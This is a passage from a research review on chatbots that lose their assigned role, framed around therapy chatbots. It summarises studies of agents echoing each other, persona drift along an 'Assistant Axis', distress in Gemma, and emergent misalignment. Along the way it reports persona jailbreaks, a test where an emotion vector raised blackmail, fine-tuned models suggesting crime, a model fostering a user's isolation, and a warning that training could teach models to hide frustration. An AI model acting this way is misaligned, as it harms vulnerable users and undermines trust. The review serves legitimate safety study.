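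Role swaps may be rare, so the test needs many replies. If the mask cut them from 2.8% to 1.2% of replies, the researcher would need about 1,200 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Those are the rates for the client-heavy and helper-heavy transcripts in the earlier invented example. In theory, the mask should have little effect on the labelled versions and a large effect on the unlabelled ones. If the labelled versions also spoke as the client much less often with the mask, that would mean predicting clients interferes with a model's ability to answer them, even when the text shows who is speaking.

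## Can a trained helper lose its role during a conversation?

A chatbot can answer a client's first message well and stop behaving like a helper ten messages later, because every new message changes the context. But published experiments contain few cases of a helper starting to act like a client. More often, a model in some other role starts acting like a helper, or a helper starts acting like an overly devoted friend.

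### The customer who spoke for the hotel

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) made pairs of language models do business with each other. In one scenario, a "customer agent" had to book a hotel room for a person who could pay up to $150 a night. The agent earned a point for every dollar below that limit and lost one for every dollar above. The other model acted for the hotel and earned points for completing the booking and for profit. Neither could see the other's instructions. Other pairs haggled over a car or industrial supplies.

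The researchers use the term "echoing" when a model abandons its own role and takes on its partner's language, outlook or aims. In one conversation, the hotel confirmed a reservation for the customer, Mr. Smith. The customer answered as the hotel would, saying "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeating the booking details, and adding, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

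The team paired 22 customers with three sellers, counting the same model at different levels of reasoning effort separately. These 66 pairings produced over 2,500 conversations, about 93% of which ended in a deal. GPT-4o read each conversation that ended in a deal in full and decided whether either side had echoed the other, and in which message it first happened. A company that measured success by completed bookings would therefore have missed every case GPT-4o found.

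Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about whether echoing had occurred in 91.1% of a sample of conversations. The paper gives the sample size as 150, but its percentages only fit 90, with 30 from each scenario. If the sample was 90, GPT-4o reported echoing in 45 conversations, and the reviewers rejected 6 of those and found 2 others that it had missed. The measured rate still depends on which model is the judge. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%.

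Rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models. The table gives the figures for some of them, including results from a fourth scenario, a medical consultation between a doctor and a patient:

| Model | Echoing in business deals | Echoing in medical consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the scenario | 15–18% (range for Flash and Pro) |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the scenario | none |
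| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the scenario | none |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the scenario | 2% |

Models that reason before answering echoed in 32.8% of business conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for models that don't. The rate was nearly the same at the low reasoning setting (32.7%) and the high one (32.9%). In the visible reasoning, the models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role.

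Stronger instructions helped only a little. In the most explicit version, the model playing the customer was told that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of its conversations, and OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

### A slide towards the helper

In all three business scenarios, customers echoed sellers more often than sellers echoed customers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this happens because, in training, the model nearly always plays the service role and a human plays the customer. Similarly, when developers instruct models to play ChatGPT users, the models often start answering questions like an assistant.

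One conversation about industrial supplies fits this explanation well. The supplier wrote that its catalogue had no details for a type of battery cell. The customer, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, then wrote its own formal offer to sell 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. The supplier had given no details to copy, so the model was doing the supplier's job rather than repeating the supplier's words.

Some of the echoing may simply come from customers mistaking the hotel for the person they were booking for. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing one customer, planned in its reasoning to provide details "back to the user", as if its employer had written the hotel's messages. This would be an easy mistake, because the employer's messages normally appear under the user label, where the hotel's presumably appeared here. "Customer agent" also sounds like a customer service job. So a customer that told the hotel "I've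 saved that offer for you" may have meant to report to its employer. But this can't explain why a customer would welcome guests to the hotel.

The comparison between customers and sellers is also uneven. The team tested many models as customers, including the ones that echoed most, but only three as sellers, which it describes as low-echoing, so some of the gap between the two roles could come from the choice of models. Having every model play both roles would make the test fairer.

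A model can stop identifying as its assigned persona and identify as the assistant instead, even without a partner to imitate. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that normally kept a persona across sessions. When an automated check-in message replaced their earlier conversation with the user, they could still chat normally, but in all ten tests, when asked directly who they were, they said they were Claude, the underlying assistant.

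This direction is reassuring for a therapy chatbot, because the training favours the role the chatbot is supposed to play. In the medical consultations, patients that echoed took on the doctor's role. After the doctor ordered tests, one patient, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, said of its own blood sugar that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". Most models never echoed in this scenario, and the researchers suggest that the doctor's authority helps to keep the roles apart. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and echoed far more in consultations than in business deals. The medical rates are less certain than the others, because the human reviewers checked only business conversations and a patient can discuss test results without playing the doctor.

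### Timing, labels and reminders

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. The researchers infer from this that the risk grows with the length of the conversation, perhaps because the model pays less attention to its instructions when they are further back. But most conversations ended before the tenth turn, so turn 7.6 usually fell near the end, when someone had to confirm the deal. Confirming a booking is the seller's job, and several of the published examples of echoing are confirmations. The stage of the conversation may therefore matter as much as its length.

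In another experiment, much of the echoing came from how the software presented the conversation. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a written persona and another respond, in conversations on topics that included emotional support. With the usual method, the client model received a transcript with fixed speaker labels and had to work out which speaker it was. Luo and Laban's method instead relabelled the transcript for each model, putting its own turns under "self" and the other model's under "partner".

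Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations with fixed labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none of those with relative labels. A judge model flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the conversations with relative labels, but by its count the rate for the worst pair still fell from 76% to 7%. Relative labels would probably have helped less in the hotel experiment, where each model already had its own messages under the assistant's label.

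Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to 9% by making every reply begin with a short statement of the model's role. The software removed this statement before passing on the message. The method probably works because it puts the role in the context just before the model starts its message. The 9% covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models, including the one that echoed most, were left out because they could not combine this format with the tools they needed.

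Reminders can also backfire. In another attempt, the software added a line such as "You are a customer agent" to the end of the model's own last message every few turns. The model then began to write these reminders itself, in one case just after telling the hotel, "You're all set for your stay". Its context now contained messages of its own that ended with a reminder, so its next message was likely to end with one too.

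### Measuring distance from the assistant

A researcher can count echoing only when the model has a partner whose role it could take over. *The Assistant Axis* describes a more general method, which measures how closely the model's internal state during a reply resembles its state when it answers as an ordinary assistant.

The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard, and had every character answer the same 240 questions. As the model wrote, they recorded its activations, the numbers inside a layer of the network, and averaged them for each character. They did the same for the model's answers as itself. Like the user role vector, the Assistant Axis is a difference between averages:

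$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h$ is an average activation and *R* is the set of characters the model played convincingly. A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average activation with *v*, written ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. Characters such as reviewers and consultants are near the assistant's end, while ghosts and hermits are far from it.

Pushing the activations along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When Qwen was instructed to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant's end, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing base models towards the assistant's end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with a description of a supportive profession, such as therapy. By this measure,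 a chatbot that moves away from the assistant role is probably also moving away from the therapist role.

To see which conversations have this effect, the researchers had other models play users in four settings, with 100 conversations per setting and up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near the assistant's end when they helped with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability or demanded that the model describe its own experience moved it away from the assistant's end. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept it close.

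A reply's position depended mostly on the message just before it, rather than on the slow build-up that the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. A therapy conversation can therefore keep a model away from the assistant's end because the client keeps writing about painful things, and a change of subject can bring it back. After one prompt had turned Qwen into a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions returned it to the assistant's range. It then refused to help with a fake passport about half the time, although it had answered every earlier request for unethical information.

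### The devoted companion

In one test conversation with Qwen 3 32B, a simulated user said they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen described itself as someone who would always listen. When the user later considered living off-grid, Qwen replied, "I will walk with you there". When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever", and did not suggest other company. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. Its position on the axis moved slowly away from the assistant's end during the conversation.

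In the published excerpts, Qwen kept offering support, but as a devoted companion who agreed with everything, which is a bad way to help someone who is cutting themselves off from other people. It never became a second client by claiming a trauma of its own or asking the user for help. The axis would not have distinguished between these two failures, since it measures how far a model has moved from the assistant, not which character it has moved towards. For example, the researchers found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more willing to answer harmful questions.

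Activation capping prevents the model from moving too far from the assistant's end. While the model writes, the software checks its position at each token and corrects the activation if the position falls below a chosen minimum, *τ*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum in the formula is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3*v* and the position rises to 10. The researchers set *τ* to about the position of a typical assistant reply and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

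When the conversation with the isolated user was replayed, the capped Qwen still offered emotional support but gently suggested connecting with other people. This test is limited because the user's messages stayed the same, and a real person might have responded differently to the new replies.

The larger test used jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character to get harmful answers. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, 65% to 88% of the jailbreaks worked, so perhaps a quarter to a third would still work with it. The researchers chose the cap's settings using these same tests, so performance on other tasks might suffer more. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it on models available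 only through a company's service.

Capping doesn't undo what a model has learned from fine-tuning either. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four versions of Qwen 3 32B to hold different beliefs about AI users. All four moved away from the original model's position on the axis, and the antisocial one moved furthest. Capping restored their position but barely changed how often they endorsed the beliefs they had learned.

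### Drift in newer models

*The Assistant Axis* tested no frontier models. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on the record of a long coding session with 1,242 user turns. At several points they copied the conversation and asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model might say it has no preferences in a new chat but answer "Python" after the coding session.

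A judge scored how much each answer sounded like the usual assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless filler text of the same length. In tests the team added in September 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly shifted. The shift appeared early in a session and did not keep growing.

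The two experiments measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that coding keeps a model close to the assistant. Ding and colleagues scored tone and stated preferences. When they asked models about their identity, the answers stayed close to the ordinary assistant's. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When they had five judges score a larger set of sessions, the judges disagreed even about whether the average change was a loss or a gain.

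One short exchange restored the usual tone in nearly every model. But that exchange included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which all but answers a question about its favourite programming language. A similar reminder might do little for a chatbot that has promised to stay with a client forever.

### Drift in the care of older adults

*The Assistant Axis* simulated its conversations with vulnerable users. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 80 real people aged 65 or over talking to a voice assistant called ARC. Over three days, each person had up to six sessions, including health check-ins, memory training and conversations about their past. ARC ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Realtime with detailed instructions for each session, and the team did not fine-tune the model further.

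A second model read the transcripts of 449 sessions and marked 455 of ARC's 4,338 turns (10.5%) as drift. In this study, drift means leaving the plan for the session. The marked turns formed 214 episodes, some of which included more than one kind:

- **Functional drift**, in 54% of episodes, meant doing something that the session did not allow. The check-ins, for example, were supposed to assess people without giving them advice.
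- **Boundary drift**, in 37%, meant crossing a limit on ARC's role. This was the main problem in the sessions on physical health.
- **Process drift**, in 12%, covered faults such as asking several unrelated questions at once or ending too soon.

None of the categories describes ARC speaking as the client. Functional drift in a check-in is closer to the opposite fault, because an assistant that gives advice when it should only ask questions is acting too much like a helper.

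Drift was least common in the sessions about people's pasts, in which they discussed memories and feelings (2.0% of turns), and most common in the sessions on physical health (24.4%). In the physical health sessions, it rose from 3% of turns at the start to 38% about two thirds of the way through. Emotional topics didn't make ARC abandon its instructions. This is compatible with the results from the Assistant Axis, because an assistant can follow every step of a session and still become too attached to the person, and it can give unrequested exercise advice while sounding exactly like an assistant.

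The labels for drift are not very reliable. In a check of 12 sessions, human annotators found 30 drifting turns, of which the model had marked only 15. In a separate check of 36 sessions, the model's and a human's ratings of how much drift each session contained agreed only weakly. Viranda and colleagues therefore treat these results as exploratory and put more weight on the parts of the treatment that ARC left out. In the physical health sessions, ARC delivered only about 54% of the required components, and a listener could easily miss such omissions in a pleasant conversation.

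### Which of these failures could come from fine-tuning data?

Echoing and a role swap in the first reply may have different causes, so the table lists them separately:

| Failure | What it looks like | What researchers measured | Could fine-tuning data explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap in the first reply | A client reports feeling low and the chatbot asks the client for advice | Wrong identities in single replies, mostly in games and role-play | Yes, if labels are missing or wrong |
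| Echoing | A customer confirms the hotel's booking | Conversations with at least one message in the partner's role | Partly, if the model has nearly always played the helper |
| Persona drift | A helper promises to be with a client forever | Position on the Assistant Axis, or changes in tone | Possibly, but the user's messages have a large effect |
| Leaving the session plan | An assistant gives advice during an assessment | Turns that broke the session's rules | Not the developer's own data in ARC's case, since the team did no fine-tuning |

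The evidence that training causes echoing is indirect. Echoing rates differ greatly between models and don't simply fall as models get larger or reason more, so training is a plausible cause. But nobody has trained the same model with and without examples of the customer's role and compared how often it echoes. For persona drift, *Social Priors* shows that fine-tuning can change where a model starts on the axis, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes the model move further during a conversation.

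A developer could run a model through the same long conversations before and after fine-tuning to see whether the new data weakened the helper role from the start or made it less stable. In the first case, the fine-tuned version is already worse in its first reply and the gap stays constant. In the second, both versions begin equally well and the fine-tuned one deteriorates faster.

Therabot's forum model went wrong in its reply to the first message, so neither drift nor gradually taking on its partner's role can explain the error.

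## When a model expresses distress, did it come from the client?

A model that expresses distress did not necessarily learn to do so from clients. Therabot's forum model, which said it was depressed, probably did learn this from depressed people. But Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose assistant from Google, also writes about despair when it fails at arithmetic for users who report no troubles of their own.

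### Distress with no client to copy

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer. Some tasks were impossible puzzles, such as reaching 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 on the way. Others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. The user usually responded with something like "No, that's not right. Try again." The model replied three to eight times in each conversation.

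Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the most negative passage in each reply and scored it for frustration from 0 to 10. A score of 1 or 2 means something like "I am confused", 5 or more counts as high frustration, and 9 or 10 means a breakdown.

Averaged over all test conditions, 35% of Gemma 27B's replies scored 5 or more. In the longest conversations the figure was over 70%, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth. One reply read, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Replies at the top of the scale contained fragments in capitals, followed by rows of crying emojis.

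The scores are only roughly right. GPT-5-mini rescored a sample of 260 replies, and 78% of its scores were within a point of the first judge's. One reply from the model OLMo, about font settings on phones, scored 5, apparently because of the phrase "unbearable text mode". But errors like this are far too rare to explain a gap between 70% and 1%.

The user in these conversations never mentions being sad or tired, so Gemma had no client's distress to echo. Its complaints also sound like those of a helper who is coping badly with the job. It apologises for letting the user down, and the words that mark its most frustrated replies include "struggling", "myself", "sorry" and "breath". Therabot's forum model sounded more like a client when it wrote about struggling to get out of bed, a problem from a person's life.

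### What sets it off

Failing at the puzzle isn't enough to upset Gemma. When the user replied "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting its answer, Gemma's frustration on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7.

Gemma's own earlier replies add to the frustration it expresses. When Soligo and colleagues replaced those replies with a note that the previous response had been omitted, but kept the rejections, frustration scores on the puzzles rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth reply, about 14% of responses scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were left in.

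The role labels hardly mattered. Another version put the whole history in a single user message, which quoted Gemma's earlier answers ("Previously you responded"), and 77% of responses still scored 5 or more by the eighth reply. Distressed words can therefore influence the next reply even when they appear under the user's label. But the quotations identified Gemma as their author, so this doesn't show that a model would pick up a client's distress in the same way.

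In a 2026 follow-up, Shah rejected Gemma's answers for 20 replies. He took conversations in which Gemma was already very frustrated, rewrote all its earlier replies to be calm, and kept rejecting its answers. Gemma was highly frustrated again within five to seven more replies. Shah concludes that the situation regenerates the frustration, so rewriting the history doesn't remove it. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because Soligo and colleagues hid every reply throughout the conversation, while Shah's Gemma could see the new, increasingly unhappy replies it wrote after the rewriting.

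Shah also told Gemma that it could type a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By the twentieth reply, it had typed it in 49% of the conversations about maths and 36% of those about other questions. It almost never did so when the user accepted its answers. The late replies often no longer sounded like a person's. Gemma called itself "this unit" and treated its deletion as an administrative procedure, which no patient in a therapy transcript would do.

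### Which stage of training it came from

All large base models are trained on a lot of text by unhappy people. If that text were the main reason Gemma expresses distress, its base model should already express more distress than other base models.

Soligo and colleagues tested this on the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families. To compare base models fairly with finished assistants, they gave each model the openings of replies from 20 of Gemma's frustrated conversations and had it write 50 continuations of each opening. Some openings stopped 20 tokens into a reply, before any emotion had appeared, and others stopped just as the first emotional words began. Claude first paraphrased all the openings so that Gemma's style would not give Gemma an advantage.

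The base models were broadly similar. On the puzzles, none had an average frustration score above 1.5. On the other questions, 14% of continuations from OLMo's base model scored 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's.

The model families diverged during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training lowered expressed frustration in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. Gemma's base model expressed high frustration in 2% of continuations from the neutral openings, and its finished assistant did so in 6%. The finished Qwen and OLMo assistants expressed high frustration in none of theirs.

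The ability to write like someone in despair probably comes from the human text that base models learn from, but how often an assistant does it depends heavily on later training. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Google's post-training data, so they could not say which part of it was responsible for the expressions of distress. Distressed people could in principle have written some of that data, but the results can be explained without assuming so. A simpler guess is that training made Gemma too eager to please and to apologise.

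Therabot's forum model expressed despair in reply to a single question, before anyone had rejected an answer, whereas Gemma's first replies were mostly calm. This difference can help a developer work out why a chatbot is gloomy. If the chatbot complains in its first reply and describes a human life, the fine-tuning data are the likelier source. If it complains only after criticism, and about its own performance, the developer should first run the same test on the model as it was before fine-tuning.

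### Calm examples against preference pairs

Soligo and colleagues tried two ways to make Gemma calmer. Both used Gemma's own replies to impossible puzzles, written with some encouragement in the prompt, such as a note that proving a puzzle impossible would also count as a win. The researchers kept only replies from conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout, then removed the encouragement from the prompts.

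The first method was ordinary fine-tuning on 650 of these calm replies, mixed with 500 general examples. It did not reduce frustration, even on puzzles. A variant using replies that Gemma had written as an enthusiastic teacher slightly increased frustration.

The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same conversation, one marked as better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated replies with calm ones. After one pass through these pairs, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs covered only number puzzles, but Gemma's replies to other questions also became calmer, and its scores on tests of maths, science and emotional understanding did not fall.

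The DPO loss helps to explain the difference. If *x* is the conversation so far, $y^+$ the calm reply and $y^-$ the frustrated one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p* is the model in training, $p_0$ is the model before training, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Soligo and colleagues set *β* to 0.1. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the calm reply five times as likely and the frustrated one a fifth as likely, the loss falls to 0.55. If both replies become five times as likely, the loss stays at 0.69. Learning what the two replies have in common therefore doesn't lower the loss.

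Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for copying everything in the calm replies, including unhelpful features. One reply that the judge scored 0 contains "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." Fine-tuning on that reply teaches the model to grovel, whereas using it in a preference pair only teaches the model to prefer it to something worse. Fine-tuning also increased Gemma's average reply from 447 words to 836 in conversations where the user was rude or disappointed, and Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer replies left more room for emotion.

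Imitation can still reduce expressed distress. Shah took 1,868 conversations in which Gemma had become frustrated, kept the rejections, and replaced the frustrated reply with a calm one, usually Gemma's own answer to the same question asked on its own. After training on these examples, the share of replies scoring 5 or more after 20 rejections fell to 0%, from 62% on one kind of question and 89% on the other. Self-deletion nearly disappeared too. The choice of examples may therefore matter as much as the method.

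Preference training was better at preventing spirals of distress than at ending them. When the researchers started Gemma partway through an extremely distressed reply, 38% of the retrained model's continuations still scored 5 or more for distress, about the same share as the base model's. A calm first reply is therefore a poor test of a therapy chatbot, and its developer also needs to check how it responds after a conversation has gone wrong.

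### A newer Gemma, and what calm replies can hide

Google's next version, Gemma 4, is much less likely to express distress. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah put it through the same rejections. It never deleted itself, but it still expressed more frustration with each rejection and did slightly worse than models from other companies.

Dhoot and Shah also edited Gemma 4's first six replies to make them sound frustrated. Gemma 3 kept the same tone after such edits, but Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply in its next replies. On maths puzzles, its frustration score stayed higher than usual but below 5. Gemma 4 also stayed closer to its normal position on the Assistant Axis. Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed between the two models.

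A calmer model may have learned not to mention its frustration. Dhoot and Shah found the opposite in Gemma 4, whose replies grew more frustrated while the reasoning it wrote before answering stayed dry and analytical. Their measurements were imprecise, but if this is right, some of Gemma 4's remaining distress may be a way of speaking to the user.

Preference training seems to have changed more than Gemma 3's wording. Soligo and colleagues found weaker signs of negative emotion inside the retrained network, even while it processed frustrated text. Training only layers 30 to 35 of the model's 62 worked nearly as well as training them all, while training only the layers from the 40th onward helped little. The researchers still warn that similar training could teach a more capable model to hide its frustration and act on it anyway.

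None of this shows that Gemma feels anything. The "signs of negative emotion" are patterns in the network that go with emotional words. Soligo and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish a coherent inner state from deliberate role-play or a learned habit of writing like a frustrated person. The same caution applies to Therabot's stated wish for life to be over.

### How a model keeps two people's feelings apart

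A model that answers a sad client has to represent the client's sadness without adopting it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied how their company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this.

They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each about a character who felt that way. To get an "emotion vector" for each emotion, they took its average activation and subtracted the average over all emotions, much as with the Assistant Axis. The vectors affect what Claude does. For example, adding the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

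To separate the speakers, the researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each had a randomly chosen emotion. An excited human might be talking to a melancholy assistant. They then worked out a new set of vectors for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was:

| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
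| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vectors for the two "present speaker" cells were very similar, and so were those for the two "other speaker" cells. But the present speaker's sadness and the other speaker's sadness pointed in nearly unrelated directions. (The researchers compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

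Claude therefore represents a feeling differently depending on whether the one feeling it is currently speaking. The researchers found no significant sign that it represents the human's emotions separately from the assistant's. The pattern was the same when they replaced the two names with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

A therapy chatbot built on a model like this can represent the client's misery while preparing a reply that isn't miserable. But the same pattern helps the model write both a sad client's next line and a sad assistant's, so a developer can't isolate the client's sadness and keep it away from the assistant.

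It also suggests why the change of speaker matters. While the client writes "I feel low all the time", the sadness belongs to the present speaker. Once the assistant's turn begins, it should belong to the other speaker. If no marker separates the turns and the model wrongly takes the client to be continuing, the sadness would still belong to the present speaker, and the next words would probably be sad too. This is an inference from the geometry, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not remove or swap any labels to test it.

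With the labels in place, Claude's emotion vectors shifted toward the emotion of its reply before it began writing. The researchers used eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood, including one from a user whose boss had fired him after fifteen years. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of each message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of measurements were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), and those at the colon matched the emotion of the coming reply much better (0.87 against 0.59). The "loving" vector was more active at the colon in all eight cases.

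Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting signal that would mark a speaker as sad even while they talked about something else, but found nothing convincing. The vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model can recover how someone felt from earlier text. If other models work the same way, a chatbot that stays gloomy for a whole conversation may be recreating the gloom from the text each time it replies. That would fit Gemma's sensitivity to its own earlier replies, although nobody has compared the two models directly. The researchers stress that their findings don't imply that Claude experiences emotions.

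### Can a bad character spread from text to model?

Correct labels would offer less protection if a model absorbed the character of everyone in its training text. The closest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other situations.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the model's first suggestions were robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model they call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. They explain that the base model had already learned to write such characters, and that fine-tuning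 on bad advice made one of them more prominent.

If that is how it works, training on the original villains might have the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar patterns in smaller models, and found dark fictional characters, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse.

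They made two kinds of training set from these documents. For one, a model wrote a suitable request for each document, and the document itself, tidied up but otherwise unchanged, became the assistant's reply. For the other, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration and wrote a new request and a new reply. The fine-tuned models then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. The results for Gemma 3 27B, all at the same learning rate, were:

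| Assistant's replies in training | Written by | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical, legal or security advice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25–35% | 4–7% |
| New replies inspired by the selected documents | GPT-4o-mini | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New replies inspired by random documents | GPT-4o-mini | 4.0% | Similar |
| The selected documents, tidied up | People | 4.6% | 32.1% |

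(The advice sets had 5,400 examples and the others 1,000, so the first row isn't a fair comparison with the rest.)

The human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. The new replies based on them produced more than twice as much misalignment and far less incoherence. They also did more harm than replies based on random documents, so the subject matter had some effect.

In both training sets, the text appeared in the assistant's turn and the loss covered only the assistant's tokens, so the result doesn't prove that words must be in the assistant's turn to affect the assistant's character. The sets differed in whether the text answered a request and whether a machine had written it. Vetter and colleagues leave open which of these differences mattered. They suggest that the new replies may have attached an existing character to the assistant's role, which a web page about a villain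 does less effectively.

Wang and colleagues had already trained models on real human answers, including poor solutions to maths problems and insecure code. The models became misaligned only when they also became somewhat incoherent, and the toxic persona was barely activated. So an answer format is apparently not enough by itself to corrupt a model. But the human answers were mostly careless rather than malicious, so they are a weak test of whether people's writing can do so.

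The form of a reply affects what a model learns from it, even when machines write all the versions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote training sets as either conversation or computer code. In one conversation, the user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on odd tastes like this can also cause misalignment. In the code version, the user requests a function, and the function returns the same sentence. Using code instead of conversation reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

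Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. They found that a fine-tuned model misbehaved more on questions that were closer to its training data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning (the average correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73). A model instructed to be evil did not show this pattern.

That resemblance is a reason for concern about a chatbot trained on a support forum. A client's question is very close to the posts that forum members were answering, so the model should reproduce the members' habits most when it answers clients. It can do so without a general change of character. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on raw web pages in the assistant's turn, the models' answers often looked like web pages, but the models did not reliably become malicious. Similarly, a model trained on sufferers' posts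 in the assistant's turn could learn to write like a sufferer and still behave well on other subjects.

None of these experiments trained a model on transcripts of clients, and none put the harmful words in the user's turn and counted them in the loss. They therefore can't show whether a client's despair, correctly labelled as the client's, would affect how a model speaks as the helper.

### A leak in the other direction

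There is evidence that the assistant's character affects how a model predicts the user. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used a message in which a user promises to request either a harmless task or a harmful one, depending on a coin toss. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to predict "heads" or "tails".

A neutral predictor would give each result of the coin toss a probability of one half, and base models came close to that. Most of the instruction-tuned models gave a higher probability to the result that led to the harmless task. Qwen 2.5 14B gave it about 83%, as if the assistant's preferences affected the coin. In one OLMo model, whose training stages are all public, the bias appeared mainly during preference training.

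Nguyen then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice, using only the assistant's turns. The users' messages were ordinary requests, yet the bias reversed in Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the harmless result only about 42% or 43% of the time after training on financial or sports advice. In larger Qwen models, the bias shrank but did not reverse.

So even when a developer masks the client's words and the loss covers only the helper's, training still changes how the model would write a client. A coin toss can't show whether training on a client's words also changes the helper. The missing comparison of masked and unmasked training could show this if raters also marked distress in the helper's replies.

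## Does dialogue written by experts fix the problem?

After two failed attempts to train a chatbot, Therabot, on other people's conversations, Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth wrote its own. Therabot's replies then became much better, and a later version reduced patients' symptoms in a clinical trial. But language models also improved in those years, and nobody has trained the same model on the old and the new data to see how much of the improvement came from the new conversations.

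### How the team wrote the dialogues

Researchers who test a psychotherapy in a clinical trial use a manual so that different therapists deliver the same treatment. The manual sets out the treatment session by session. One session might explain how anxiety works, and another might cover behavioural activation, in which a depressed client resumes activities they have dropped.

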